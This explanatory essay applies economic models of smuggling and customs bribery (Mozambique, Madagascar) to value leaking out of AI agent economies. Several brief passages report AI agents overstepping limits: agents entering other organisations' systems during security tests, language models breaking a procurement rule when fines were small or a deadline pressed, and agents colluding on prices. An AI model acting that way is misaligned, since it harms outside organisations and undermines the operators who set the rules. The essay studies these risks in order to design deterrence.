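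Heavier penalties for officials can also backfire. Mookherjee and Png (1995), in *Corruptible Law Enforcers*, studied how to pay a corruptible inspector who monitors a factory's pollution, and found that a higher penalty for corruption may increase pollution. A customs example shows how this could happen. Suppose an inspector gets no share of fines, finds hidden goods in one container out of three, and needs to gain at least 20 per container to make opening it worth the effort. With an expected loss of 15 from being punished, the inspector gains 87.5 from each bribe, or about 29 for each container opened, and so keeps opening them. If the government raises the expected loss to 75, the gain falls to about 19 per container. The inspector stops looking, and importers pay neither the duty nor the bribe. Mookherjee and Png still concluded that bribery is an inefficient way to make inspectors work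 and that society should eliminate it.

### Bribes to evade and bribes to pass

So far the importer and the official have both gained from the bribe, which economists call collusive corruption. In coercive corruption, an official demands money from a trader who is entitled to pass. This raises the cost of crossing legally, but only collusive bribes let value cross a boundary against the rules.

Sequeira and Djankov (2014), in *Corruption and firm behavior*, measured both kinds of corruption at the ports of Maputo, Mozambique, and Durban, South Africa. Firms there must use clearing agents, who handle the paperwork and pay any bribes. Eight agents recorded the bribes on a random sample of 1,300 shipments.

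| | Maputo | Durban |
|---|---|---|
| Shipments with a bribe | 53% | About 35% |
| Average bribe compared with port costs | 129% | 32% |
| Average bribe compared with the official's monthly salary | 24% | 4% |
| Main recipients | Customs officials (80%) | Document clerks (38.5%) and security agents (24%) |
| What officials mainly used to obtain bribes | Tariffs | Storage charges |

To check whether agents were hiding some payments, Sequeira and Djankov sent observers with them on randomly chosen shipments. The agents reported 15 per cent fewer bribes when observers were present, apparently because officials became more cautious.

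A customs official in Maputo cleared about 50 shipments a month. If he kept every bribe, his bribes would have totaled more than six times his salary, even though that salary was among the highest in Mozambique's public administration.

Mozambican importers bribed border officials at the port of Maputo to evade tariffs. South African firms that used the port owed no Mozambican duty, but they had to leave a refundable bond, based on the Mozambican tariff, while their goods crossed the country. Officials threatened to raise the bond unless the firm paid a bribe. South African and Mozambican tariffs were practically unrelated, so Sequeira and Djankov could compare similar South African firms whose goods happened to face high or low Mozambican tariffs. A firm whose main import faced a 20 per cent Mozambican tariff was about 13 per cent less likely to choose Maputo than one whose main import faced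 2.5 per cent.

Many firms avoided the port of Maputo by shipping through Durban. The South African town of Nelspruit is 171 kilometres from Maputo and 992 from Durban, and sending a container to Durban cost about 1,000 dollars more, three or four times the average bribe. Sequeira and Djankov suggest, though they acknowledge they cannot prove it, that firms disliked not knowing how large the bribe would be. Bribes per ton varied much more in Maputo, and a firm could not easily check a clearing agent's sudden request for cash. Firms with low-tariff goods avoided Maputo less, which they should not have done if firms simply considered it a poor port.

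The bribes paid for tariff evasion were very small compared with the duty. Sequeira and Djankov put them at 0.2 per cent of the duty owed. *Corruption, trade costs, and gains from tariff liberalization* (Sequeira, 2016) puts them at about 7 per cent, based on the agents' rule of thumb that a bribe cut the declared value or quantity by half. Economists call this pattern the Tullock paradox. In the bargain above, the bribe was more than half of the duty. An official who willingly accepts 7 per cent must expect to lose less than that by taking the bribe, so Maputo's officials probably saw little risk of punishment. They also seem to have received a much smaller share of the surplus than the importers.

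### What a tariff cut did to bribes

In 2008 Mozambique removed its tariffs on many South African goods, on a schedule from a 1996 regional agreement. This timing is useful because importers in 2008 had not chosen which tariffs would fall. Sequeira tracked more than 1,000 shipments into Mozambique before and after the change.

| | 2007 | 2008 | 2011–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipments with a bribe | 80% | 26% | 16% |
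| Average bribe per ton (meticais, adjusted for inflation) | 2,164 | 280 | 494 |
| Commonest reason | Tariff evasion (61%) | Congestion (59%) | Congestion (38%) |

Some of this fall had other causes, since bribery also declined on goods whose tariffs did not change. By comparing the two groups, Sequeira estimated that removing a tariff reduced the probability of a bribe by 30 per cent and the amount paid by 20 per cent.

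Officials do not seem to have replaced the lost income by taking bribes for other reasons. Congestion did become the most common reason for a bribe, but only 26% of shipments in 2008 involved a bribe for any reason, while in 2007 about 31% had involved a bribe for some reason other than tariff evasion.

Mozambique imported little more from South Africa after the tariff cut. Sequeira suggests that many importers had not been paying the full tariff, so removing it saved them less than it appeared to. This probably explains only part of the weak response. For a good worth 100 with a 20 per cent tariff, an honest importer's cost falls from 120 to 100, or by 17 per cent. If an importer declares half the value and pays 7 per cent of the tariff saved as a bribe, the cost falls from 110.7 to 100, or by about 10 per cent. On these figures, evasion would shrink the response by about 40 per cent, which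 is too little to explain why imports barely rose.

### Choosing the inspector in Madagascar

Many customs services assign import declarations to inspectors at random so that an importer cannot arrange a deal with one in advance. *Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2023) tested whether officials followed this rule at Toamasina, Madagascar's main port. The port had 16 inspectors on average, and each oversaw about $17 million of tax revenue a year.

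A typical customs broker, who files declarations for importers, handled 173 declarations in half a year. By chance, an inspector who dealt with 6 per cent of the port's declarations would have received about 10 of them. Receiving 40 by chance would be very unlikely. Chalendard and colleagues looked for inspectors and brokers who were paired improbably often, allowing for differences in how fast inspectors worked. About one declaration in ten went to an inspector who received more of that broker's declarations than chance would plausibly explain.

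These declarations carried higher taxes and lower declared prices than others, but inspectors cleared them faster, recorded fraud less often and raised the declared values by less. Chalendard and colleagues tested several innocent explanations, including familiarity between inspector and broker, heavy workloads and work outside normal hours, and the pattern remained. They did not observe any bribes, but they think brokers paid staff in the computer department, the port manager or both to get a friendly inspector.

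Without the scheme, the suspect declarations would have yielded an estimated 26 per cent more tax, and the whole port 3 per cent more. These estimates cover only deals that depended on choosing the inspector, not any that a broker struck with an inspector assigned at random.

A few people were involved in most of the loss. In a typical half-year, the inspector responsible for the largest loss let through goods on which about 677,000 dollars of tax went unpaid, roughly 120 times her salary for the period. If brokers paid only 7 per cent of the unpaid tax in bribes, as in Mozambique, and she kept it all, she would have received more than eight times her salary.

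After seeing early results, the head of customs disciplined some inspectors, suspended the head of the computer department and took the job of assigning inspectors away from customs. From 18 November 2017, GasyNet, a company that already analysed risks for customs, used its own software to assign declarations to inspectors at random, and the suspicious pairings almost disappeared.

About four months later, the pairings between inspectors and favoured brokers came back. Computer staff had found a way to switch off the automatic message that told GasyNet about a new declaration, so GasyNet never assigned it. They withheld 1,275 of 17,736 declarations, about 7 per cent, and many of these went to inspectors who had favoured the same brokers before the reform. Among the declarations that GasyNet did assign, inspectors gave no special treatment to any broker. This is strong evidence that manipulation,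 not familiarity, had produced the original pattern.

Chalendard and colleagues estimated that the port would have collected 2.6 per cent more tax in the year after the reform if nobody had bypassed the new system. That is only slightly less than the 3 per cent lost before the reform, even though there was almost no bypassing in the first few months. Both figures are rough, but once the bypass was in use, the scheme may have cost at least as much as it did before the reform.

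### Capture above the checkpoint

The deals in Toamasina depended on people the importer never met at the counter. An importer with enough money can bribe someone even more senior for an exemption, a licence or protection. The bargain works in the same way, but one payment can cover many shipments. Suppose an importer brings in 100 cargoes a year, each with a duty of 100. Inspectors who take bribes face an expected loss of 15 per cargo, or 1,500 in all. A minister who grants a single exemption may risk far less, and the importer avoids the penalty for a false declaration because every declaration is true.

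A corrupt exemption is very hard to detect in customs data. Fisman and Wei found no sign of evasion among fully exempt Chinese imports, but that would be expected whether importers had earned the exemptions honestly or bought them. Chalendard and colleagues' test could also miss such corruption, because they left out members of a trusted-trader programme whose goods face minimal checks. An official who controls admission to such a programme can sell something more valuable than a lenient inspector can.

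Licences create the same opportunity for bribery. Whoever issues Benin's new rice permits makes decisions worth far more than those of an officer who stops a motorcycle. Bribery would be profitable there, but this does not show that it has occurred.

Protection from above also changes an honest inspector's choice. In the bargain at the start, the official lost nothing by refusing a bribe. Suppose instead that the smuggler has a patron who can move a stubborn inspector to a remote post, and that the inspector would lose 20 from the move. Letting the cargo through still carries an expected loss of 15, so the inspector would do it even without a bribe. Nearly a third of the inspectors whom Chalendard and colleagues surveyed said that traders regularly threatened them.

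High pay can make border officials more likely to cooperate with smugglers. Becker and Stigler's wage premium gives officials a reason to fear dismissal, but it works only if the person who can dismiss them wants the law enforced. If the smuggler's patron controls dismissals, a well-paid inspector has more to lose by being honest than a poorly paid one.

### Which remedies have worked

Customs inspectors at Madagascar's port of Toamasina earned about 21 times the country's income per person, received 5 to 20 per cent of the fines they issued, and could win performance bonuses. Bribery still occurred there and in Maputo, where customs officials were also well paid, which suggests that high pay alone does not prevent it. This fits Becker and Stigler's theory, in which high pay deters bribery only when combined with monitoring and punishment. In a survey of Madagascar's inspectors, only 6 per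 cent said the customs service punished unethical conduct. Neither case shows how much bribery there would have been at lower pay.

Rotating customs officials may reduce collusion but increase coercion. Long-serving inspectors in Toamasina handled more suspect declarations than newcomers, so moving people should disrupt deals that rely on trust. But Maputo's customs service moved some officials after as little as six weeks, and Sequeira and Djankov think this encouraged them to demand large bribes without caring whether firms came back. Comparing the two ports gives only weak evidence for this tradeoff, because they differed in many other ways.

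Whether performance contracts work depends on what the customs service measures. The most corrupt inspectors in Toamasina collected more tax per declaration than their colleagues because the scheme brought them the most valuable cargoes, so a bonus based on revenue would have rewarded them. They did worse than their colleagues only when Chalendard and colleagues compared declarations with similarly high potential tax yields. In a separate randomised trial in Madagascar, Chalendard, Duhaut and colleagues (2020) found that better information helped inspectors curb fraud, but corruption seemed to weaken the effect.

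Digital clearance can remove the meeting at which an official asks for money. In Durban, where agents filed their documents online, customs officials were not the main recipients of bribes, but port staff still collected them by threatening to move cargo to expensive depots. In Toamasina, software meant to prevent collusion gave the computer staff an opportunity to take bribes. The studies in which digital customs systems reduced evasion do not show whether bribery also fell, because inspectors with better data can catch more fraud even if some still take bribes.

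Random assignment worked in Madagascar as long as the people who profited from the old system could not interfere with it. GasyNet exposed the bypass by comparing its list of declarations with the list of those that had cleared customs. Records that officials cannot alter, such as container weights measured by the port operator, provide a similar check on what an importer declares.

Mozambique's tariff cut reduced the duty importers could avoid, so officials had less to offer in return for bribes. Countries that hired private inspectors collected more duty. Tariff cuts are harder to afford in a country such as Madagascar, where customs provides 48 per cent of tax revenue.

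Each of these reforms also needs a senior official willing to enforce it. Fernandes, Raballand and Chalendard, three of the economists who studied Toamasina, argue in a World Bank blog post that large revenue gains are possible with little investment if political leaders support reforming officials and protect them from retaliation. They worked with the customs service on the reform, so they are not neutral judges of it. In their paper, they and their co-author thank Éric Rabenja, the former head of customs, for carrying out the reforms "at high personal cost".

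## What corresponds to the border in an AI agent economy?

At Toamasina, the boundary was a port, its inspectors and the software that assigned inspectors to cargoes. In a market of AI agents, the boundary is a set of rules about what agents may buy, sell and exchange. Companies enforce these rules through software, contracts and control of accounts.

### Sandbox economies and their permeability

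*Virtual Agent Economies*, a paper mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, classifies sandbox economies by origin and permeability. Origin is whether someone builds the economy on purpose or it emerges as people start to use agents. Permeability is how much events inside and outside the economy can affect each other. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | Barely permeable | Highly permeable |
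|---|---|---|
| Intentional | A test market where agents trade play money | An agent currency that owners can freely exchange for dollars |
| Emergent | Prepaid AI credits that each vendor ties to one account | Agents that shop with their owners' bank cards |

Account-bound credits already exist. *ClawCoin* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent cannot transfer its computing quota to another agent or move a prepaid balance to another vendor.

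The case for limiting permeability is that a crisis among agents could spread beyond the sandbox. *Virtual Agent Economies* cites the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading apparently caused a sudden fall in share prices. But sealing the sandbox completely would destroy its value. In one of the paper's examples, two people's agents want the same holiday accommodation, and one gives way in return for agent currency, which it can spend on a later request. The currency has value only because some of those requests lead to real rooms and services.

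The paper therefore suggests a partial barrier. Agents would pay each other in their own currency, and owners could exchange it for ordinary money under rules that might include human oversight. The paper expects a vast and highly permeable agent economy to emerge unless people act deliberately to shape it. No single company can prevent this, because permeability depends on everyone's choices. Benin had a similar problem when it raised its tax on cars in transit and some of the trade moved to Togo. A platform that restricts conversion may likewise lose users to one that does not.

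Permeability is different from leakage. If agents may freely spend dollars anywhere, the economy is highly permeable, but nothing leaks because no rule forbids that spending. The smuggling model applies only once someone has imposed a restriction.

### Matching the terms

| Smuggling model | Agent economy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Border | A rule on converting credits, or on buying outside goods and labour | Agents may pay each other but may not hire people |
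| Price gap (*g*) | The extra value a credit fetches outside | A credit worth 60 cents to its owner sells for 90 |
| Unit cost of crossing (*c*) | Transfer fees, disguise and the search for a partner | Writing a worthless report to justify a payment |
| Detection probability (*π*) | The chance that the operator discovers and punishes the deal | Software flags a payment far above the usual price |
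| Penalty rate (*f*) | A fine or lost deposit, on top of confiscated credits | The owner forfeits a security deposit |
| Legal gateway | A permitted exchange | A window that buys back credits up to a monthly limit |
| Gatekeeper | Whoever can let value through | An employee who approves exchanges or sets the limit |

Suppose a platform sells credits for 1 dollar each and does not buy them back. An owner's agents have earned 10,000 more credits than the owner has a good use for, so each extra credit is worth only 60 cents to the owner. Another user will pay 90 cents, a price gap of 50 per cent.

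To get around the rule, the owner's agent "buys" a worthless dataset from the other user's agent for 10,000 credits, and the other user sends the owner 9,000 dollars through a bank. The platform's records show an ordinary purchase, as customs records do when an importer presents a false invoice. If the operator catches one such deal in ten, confiscates the credits and fines the owner their value, and the crossing costs 2 per cent, the break-even gap is about 24 per cent and the owner's expected profit is about 1,380 dollars.

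If the platform opens a window that buys credits for 85 cents, the illegal price is only 6 per cent better and the illegal deal is no longer worthwhile. Value still leaves the sandbox economy, but legally. The window reduces leakage but increases permeability, so it suits an operator who wants to supervise the outflow and does little for one who wants to prevent it.

People can also bring in outside money to buy influence. *Virtual Agent Economies* proposes giving every user the same amount of agent currency, so that their agents can bid for shared resources on equal terms. Suppose 1,000 users receive 100 credits each, and a firm pays 50 of them 20 dollars apiece to transfer their credits to its agent. For 1,000 dollars, the firm now has 5,100 credits, 51 times as many as an ordinary user. Only 5 per cent of all credits have changed hands against the rules, but that may be enough to win any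 auction the firm cares about. The leakage share is a poor measure of the harm here.

The paper proposes requiring proof that each account belongs to a different person. This would stop the firm from opening 50 false accounts, but not from paying 50 real people. Brazilian travellers resold their allowances of official dollars in much the same way.

An experiment suggests that agents will trade influence if it controls something scarce. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, set up 24 simulated worlds, each with six agents that could work, transfer energy, vote and send messages. In six worlds the elected agent decided who got the paid tasks, and agents exchanged votes for access to tasks three times. This never happened in six other worlds where the winner lacked that power. The numbers are small and no outside money was involved, but an outsider would have had influence to buy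 only in the worlds where the winner assigned the paid tasks.

### Real-money trading in online games

Online games have had this kind of border for decades. Players earn a currency inside the game, and most publishers forbid them to sell it for real money. Many sell it anyway, and "gold farmers" earn and sell it for a living. Heeks (2010), in *Understanding "Gold Farming" and Real-Money Trading*, put the number of gold farmers at about 400,000, mostly in China, and the trade at more than 1 billion dollars a year. Another estimate he cites is ten times as large.

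The economist Edward Castronova described a "membrane" between virtual and real economies that lets some value through, an idea close to permeability. The sociologist Vili Lehdonvirta argued in 2005 that real-world macroeconomic theories do not apply inside games. Heeks disagreed, at least about gold farming, because black-market prices responded to supply and competition much as prices do elsewhere.

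| Game currency | Black-market price, June 2005 | November 2009 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| World of Warcraft, 100 gold | $10.00 | $0.84 | −92% |
| EVE Online, 10 million ISK | $3.00 | $0.50 | −83% |
| EverQuest II, 10 platinum | $150.00 | $2.80 | −98% |
| Final Fantasy XI, 1 million gil | $24.00 | $28.30 | +18% |

Heeks attributes the price falls mainly to new firms that undercut the old ones. Farmers also became more productive. In the early 2000s a World of Warcraft farmer typically earned 200 to 300 gold in a twelve-hour shift, and a few years later could fairly easily earn 100 gold an hour. The lower price was therefore not a sign that publishers were suppressing the trade, which continued, as the cocaine trade did when its price fell.

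Bans and redesigns had some effect, usually for a short time. The publisher of Final Fantasy XI, the exception in the table, worked very hard to suppress farming, though Heeks notes that an earlier starting date changes the picture. In 2009 the publisher of EVE Online banned hundreds of farmers and then a major trader, and the game's currency rose 72 per cent against the dollar, despite a longer-term decline. RuneScape's currency held its value for several months around a major redesign to curb gold farming, then fell again. Prices jumped every year around the Chinese New Year, when farmers took a holiday. Since prices reacted so quickly to a brief loss of supply, the later falls suggest that new supply soon replaced what the bans had removed.

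The trade survived partly because publishers could see the in-game side of each deal but not the real-world payment. *Challenges of Securing Massively Multiplayer Online Games* (2023) explains that the game does not record the payment, so security teams have to look for players with a history of suspicious trades. *No Silk Road for Online Gamers!* (2018) instead looked for clusters in a game's trading network and checked the results against data from two websites that sold game currency.

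Researchers disagree about whether publishers should suppress the trade. Castronova argued that gold farming harms other players enough to justify controls. Heeks replied that it also gives poor workers a living, and found little evidence for the common complaint that it causes in-game inflation. *Market Interventions in a Large-Scale Virtual Economy* (2022) reports Lehdonvirta's suggestion that some players, such as those who care most about achievement, may benefit.

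Some publishers opened legal gateways. Sony allowed real-money trading on two EverQuest II servers through its Station Exchange service, where players spent an average of 46 dollars a year. Heeks estimated that players overall spent about 10 dollars a year on gold farming, and inferred that the risks of the black market might suppress 78 per cent of the trade. The 78 per cent figure is probably too high, because players who wanted to trade had good reason to choose those two servers.

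Later gateways were tokens, such as the bonds Jagex introduced in RuneScape in 2013 and the WoW Token Blizzard introduced in World of Warcraft in 2015. A player buys a token from the publisher for real money and sells it to another player for game currency. The second player redeems it, mainly for subscription time.

Suppose a token costs 20 dollars and sells for 200,000 gold. Anyone can buy 10,000 gold legally for 1 dollar, so a black-market seller has to charge less, because the legal route carries no risk of fraud or a ban. A farmer who can supply that much gold for 40 cents can still compete. The farmer cannot use the token to earn dollars, because the publisher never pays cash for gold. The token lets outside money in but not back out, like the platform in the earlier example that sells credits but does not buy them back. It also removes part of the border, since players may now buy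 an advantage that was against the old rules.

### How agents pay each other

The systems that agents use today have few such restrictions. Agentverse, a platform for hosting agents, lets them pay through Stripe (an ordinary payment company), in USDC (a digital token worth a dollar) or in its own currency. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) reports that Agentverse's registry listed more than 36,000 agents in early 2026, though not all of them were necessarily active.

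The most widely used payment protocol designed for agents is x402. An agent asks a website for data or computing, and the site replies with a price. The agent signs a payment, usually in USDC. An intermediary called a facilitator records the payment on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, and pays the network fee. The seller can spend the money anywhere. Both systems fit the prediction that agent economies will be highly permeable by default.

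Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, counted 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, the main blockchain they studied, from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. These payments totaled 44.1 million dollars, an average of about 32 cents. A rougher count on a second blockchain, Solana, added 49.5 million payments worth 9 million dollars. The researchers then traced who had funded the accounts on Base to see how many payments were between different parties.

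| Where the money went | Share of payments | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Back to the payer, or around a closed loop | 21.2% | $23.9 million |
| To an account in the same linked group | 63.8% | $7.4 million |
| Outside any group they could identify | 15.0% | $12.8 million |

In the largest linked group, 337 accounts made 31.6 million payments to one recipient, which returned 98 per cent of the money to the account that had funded them. The operator's net cost was about 6,900 dollars. Operators have a reason to do this because public rankings list services by number of payments, and some digital tokens are marketed on the same figures.

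Only about $188,000 can be shown to have gone from unlinked payers to services in the main x402 catalogue. Independent trade could total as much as $20.3 million if the linked groups are companies that handle payments for real customers, but even that is tiny compared with the trade in game gold. Payment counts are therefore a poor guide to the inside value, *V*, of an agent economy.

Growth has also been uneven. Payments on Base reached 64 million in November 2025 but averaged only about 145,500 a day, or roughly 4.4 million a month, from January to June 2026. The largest sustained fall began on 1 January, when the main facilitator started charging a fee for each payment. Several of the linked groups wound down in the same month, so the fee may not have been the only cause.

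### Where the comparison is weak

Crossing a digital boundary costs very little. Ling and colleagues estimate that network fees for all the payments on Base came to about 356,000 dollars, or a quarter of a cent per payment. A smoker cannot profitably drive across a state line for one pack of cigarettes, but an agent could split 10,000 dollars into one-dollar payments for about 26 dollars in fees. A limit on transfer size would therefore hardly slow it down.

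The cost of trusting a partner can be much higher. Around 2010, moving gold between two World of Warcraft accounts cost almost nothing, yet sellers received $2 to $4.50 per 1,000 gold while buyers paid about $10. Fear of fraud probably explains much of that difference. Agents may be able to avoid this problem with software contracts that hold a payment and release it once the other side has delivered, which *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) describes. An illegal exchange of credits for USDC could work the same way if both are on a blockchain. Unlike traders between Benin and Nigeria, smugglers would then not need relatives across the border, but both halves of the deal would be on record.

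The x402 ledger is public and lists every payment, but it does not identify who controls the accounts, so estimates of independent trade on Base differ by a factor of more than 100. *Virtual Agent Economies* proposes tamper-proof ledgers and verified identities for agents, and mentions that regulators might outlaw dealings with unregistered agents. These measures would make false accounts easier to find but would not reveal a bank transfer between two owners, so the operator would still face the same problem as a game publisher.

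The penalty is harder to translate than any other term. Xu notes that nobody can fine or imprison an agent "in any meaningful way". At present a person or company holds the bank account or the keys to the agent's funds, and can be fined. Xu wants agents to hold their own assets, with their reputation at stake if they default, but an owner could abandon an agent with a bad reputation and start another. In the credit example, an operator that can fine the owner has to catch about 19 per cent of deals to make them unprofitable, compared with 32 per cent if it can only confiscate the credits.

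The law does not settle who should be liable for a leak. *Virtual Agent Economies* describes how hard it is to divide responsibility between an agent's creator, the firm that deploys it and its user, and suggests treating a coordinated group of agents as a single accountable body, like a company. The choice of who is liable affects who has a reason to prevent leaks. A liable owner will supervise their own agent, while a liable platform will monitor every agent on it and may refuse honest customers to protect itself.

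An agent may also cross the border without any prospect of profit. *Virtual Agent Economies* warns of "agent traps", websites or messages designed to trick an agent into spending its owner's money or revealing private information. Only the thief gains, so fining the owner encourages better safeguards but does not deter the thief. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their agents had entered other organisations' computer systems during security tests, apparently to achieve the test's goal and not to make money. A smaller price gap or a well-run exchange would not prevent that kind of crossing. The operator has to make it technically harder, or remove whatever in the agent's task makes it useful.

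## What happens as the value inside an agent economy grows?

An agent economy that doubles in size doesn't necessarily leak a larger share of its value. People who evade its rules weigh the price gap on each unit against the cost and risk of moving it, and neither depends directly on the economy's total value. Growth matters mainly because the operator's checks, limits and fines may not keep up with it.

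### The leakage share

On each unit of value, someone who crosses illegally earns (1 − *π*)*g* − *π*(1 + *f*) − *c* on average. Suppose the cost of crossing rises with the share that already leaks, so that *c* = *ks*, where *k* measures how steeply it rises. The first people to sell credits on the side use partners they trust and believable disguises. Later ones have to settle for riskier partners and clumsier invoices. If anyone can join in, people keep crossing until the average gain falls to zero, at which point

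*s* = [(1 − *π*)*g* − *π*(1 + *f*)] / *k*

This equation applies the smuggling models to agent economies. It is not a published result, and nobody has tested it on a real one.

Suppose the price gap is 30 per cent, the fine equals the value of the credits, *k* is 0.35 and the operator catches one deal in ten. The leakage share is (0.27 − 0.20)/0.35, or 20 per cent. If inside value is 100 million dollars, 20 million leaks. Inside value does not appear in the equation, so if it doubles and nothing else changes, the share stays at 20 per cent and the leak doubles to 40 million.

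This assumes that the cost of crossing rises with the share that leaks, not with the amount. It may, because a sham sale is easier to hide among a thousand real ones than among ten. But if leakage is limited by the small number of outsiders willing and able to buy illegal credits, the cost depends on the amount. The leak would then stay at 20 million when the economy doubled, and the share would fall to 10 per cent.

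### How growth can raise the share

| What happens when inside value doubles to 200 million | Change in the model | Leakage share | Amount leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything keeps pace | None | 20% | 40 million |
| The number of checks stays the same | *π* falls from 10% to 5% | 53% | 106 million |
| The conversion quota stays the same | *g* rises from 30% to 40% | 46% | 91 million |
| A new route becomes worth opening | *k* falls from 0.35 to 0.25 | 28% | 56 million |
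| Deals double in size but the fine stays the same | *f* falls from 1 to 0.5 | 34% | 69 million |

If all four changes happened together, crossing would pay on every unit in the economy.

The biggest problem is that the number of checks is fixed. In the example, the operator can check 10 million dollars' worth of deals. While inside value is below about 77 million, those checks cover more than 13 per cent of deals, which is enough to stop all leakage. Above 77 million, each extra dollar of inside value adds about 86 cents to the leak. An operator who sees a leakage share of 20 per cent may therefore expect a fifth of any new business to leak, when more than four fifths will.

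Concentrating the checks would not reduce the total leakage. *Optimal hybrid tax enforcement* (2026) shows that when audits are costly, a tax authority does best to audit some reports just often enough to deter evasion and leave the rest unaudited. With 200 million dollars' worth of deals in the agent economy, the operator could protect 77 million this way. About 86 per cent of the other 123 million would leak, which again comes to 106 million. The operator could choose which deals to protect, such as bids for shared resources, but the protection fails if owners can relabel those deals as the unprotected kind.

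A conversion quota limits how many credits owners may legally exchange for ordinary money. Suppose outsiders pay 91 cents for a credit. When the quota covers a fifth of all credits, an extra one is worth 70 cents to its owner, so the gap is 30 per cent. If the economy doubles and the quota does not, it covers only a tenth, and more owners are left with credits they cannot use. An extra credit may then be worth only 65 cents, which widens the gap to 40 per cent. The leakage share of 46 per cent in the table is somewhat too high, because illegal sales use up some of the surplus. *Virtual Agent Economies* discusses a proposal to set a fairly low limit on exchanging local community currencies. In a growing economy, the operator could keep the gap from widening by setting the quota as a percentage of credits earned rather than as a fixed number.

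Some routes have a fixed cost, such as writing software that generates plausible sham purchases. Suppose that software costs 50,000 dollars, can move up to a tenth of inside value, and earns its owner 10 per cent of what it moves. At an inside value of 1 million dollars it would earn at most 10,000 dollars, so nobody would build it. At 10 million it could earn 100,000, which is more than it costs.

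For software, this threshold may be very low, because one person can write a program that everyone can use. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to AI models in places where the developers do not sell it. Of the 17 services it identified, 11 ran on open-source software for pooling and reselling model access, mainly OneAPI and a version derived from it. A new reseller has hardly any fixed cost to recover, so such a route can open while the market is still small.

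### Penalties that stay flat

If an operator charges a flat fine of 10,000 dollars, the penalty rate falls from 1 to 0.5 as deals grow from 10,000 to 20,000 dollars. Gatekeepers pose the same problem, because an employee who can raise an account's conversion limit risks losing the same salary however large the favour.

In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model a similar problem within a market. An agent with a good reputation attracts more business and handles more of other people's money, which it can steal before starting again under a new name. Suppose stealing would let it keep half of that money, honest work would earn it a 5 per cent fee, and starting again would cost it 1,000 dollars. If the agent considers only the present, it gains more by stealing once it handles more than about 2,200 dollars.

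Gatta and colleagues examine deposits that the platform takes if the agent cheats. A deposit worth 30 per cent of the money handled raises the threshold for temptation to about 6,700 dollars, and one of 45 per cent removes the temptation at any size. The deposit works because it grows with the business, but it also ties up honest agents' money. This calculation leaves out the future earnings a thief gives up, which the full model includes. Those earnings grow with reputation, so a larger agent is not always more tempted.

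An operator can make other penalties grow with the economy too. In a simulated market described in *Institutional AI* (2026), the regulator set penalties as a share of profits, up to 100 per cent for one firm. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests confining offending agents to restricted markets and keeping them out of high-value deals. The offender then loses more as the economy grows, because it is shut out of more trade. But confinement only works if the offender cannot return under a new identity.

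All of this assumes agents respond to expected penalties, but some do not. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve language models buy supplies for a simulated company. A state regulation required certified suppliers for purchases above 1,000 dollars. The cheapest certified supplier charged 5,200 dollars and the cheapest uncertified one 2,800. When the rule was a command with no mention of a fine, eleven of the models obeyed it at least 96 per cent of the time.

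Okamoto and colleagues then added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was 2,400 dollars. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100 to 34 per cent, apparently because it treated the fine as the price of breaking the rule. With a likely audit and a fine of 7,200 dollars, its compliance returned to 100 per cent. Five other models obeyed every time despite the small fine. Each figure comes from at most 25 trials, so small differences mean little, but a fall of 66 points is far too large to be chance.

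So for some agents a flat command works better than a weak threat, although the formula predicts that any threat helps. News of enforcement can also deter violations. When the rule was worded neutrally and the fine was small, telling Grok 4.1 Fast that another company had been fined raised its compliance from 8 to 92 per cent. But when a user mentioned an urgent deadline, every model's compliance fell to 9 per cent or less under the same wording and fine.

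An owner who wants to evade a rule can also choose a model that won't refuse. Average compliance ranged from 43.5 to 89.5 per cent across the twelve models. An operator should not rely on agents to refuse unless it also controls which models may trade.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) tested fines on competing agents that set prices. The same language model, prompted to act as a warden, imposed the fines, which generally had little effect on collusion. The fines came to only a few per cent of profits, so standard deterrence theory would also predict little effect.

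### When growth narrows the gap

Growth can also reduce leakage. If a larger agent economy offers more things to buy, owners have less reason to sell their credits outside. Suppose new services raise the inside worth of an extra credit from 70 to 75 cents while outsiders still pay 91. The gap falls from 30 to 21 per cent. At a detection rate of 10 per cent, selling outside is profitable only if the gap is at least 22 per cent, so leakage stops, however large the economy has become.

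This requires agents to spend their credits when new uses appear. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, put 100 agents in charge of a simulated town for up to 26 weeks. When they gave 20 of the agents extra cash, those agents still held 96.7 per cent of it at the end of the run. A twelvefold increase in tourist demand raised business revenue 4.6 times, but wages barely moved and businesses changed the prices of only 0.3 per cent of menu items.

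If real agents hoard like this, credits will pile up while the services they might be spent on go unused. An owner with a large idle balance has good reason to look for an outside buyer. The simulated town had no outside buyers and a fixed money supply, so the simulation shows how a surplus could build up but not whether it would leak.

A failure inside the economy can suddenly widen the gap. In the simulated markets of *Agent Bazaar* (2026), firms sometimes undercut each other until the market collapsed, and a single operator with many false identities could flood a market with fraudulent listings. After either failure, owners would want to get out, so the number of people trying to cross the boundary could jump even as credits lost value inside.

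### When people expect the boundary to open

The outside price of credits can also jump when people expect the operator to relax its rules. Similarly, the black-market price of the dollar in Brazil rose when people expected a devaluation, before any more dollars had crossed the border.

Suppose a credit is worth $0.70 inside and $0.91 outside. People then hear that the operator may open the boundary in a few months, which would make a credit worth $1.40. If they think the chance is one in two, outside buyers will pay about $1.15, ignoring interest, so the outside price rises by more than 25% overnight.

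A higher outside price can go with less leakage or with much more, depending on whether people inside hear the same news. If they do, they can hold their credits and convert them legally later, so a credit is now worth about 1.05 dollars to them. The gap shrinks from 30 to about 10 per cent and the illegal trade stops. But if owners have told their agents to sell spare credits at anything above 75 cents, and nobody updates the instruction, the gap is about 65 per cent and crossing is profitable on every unit.

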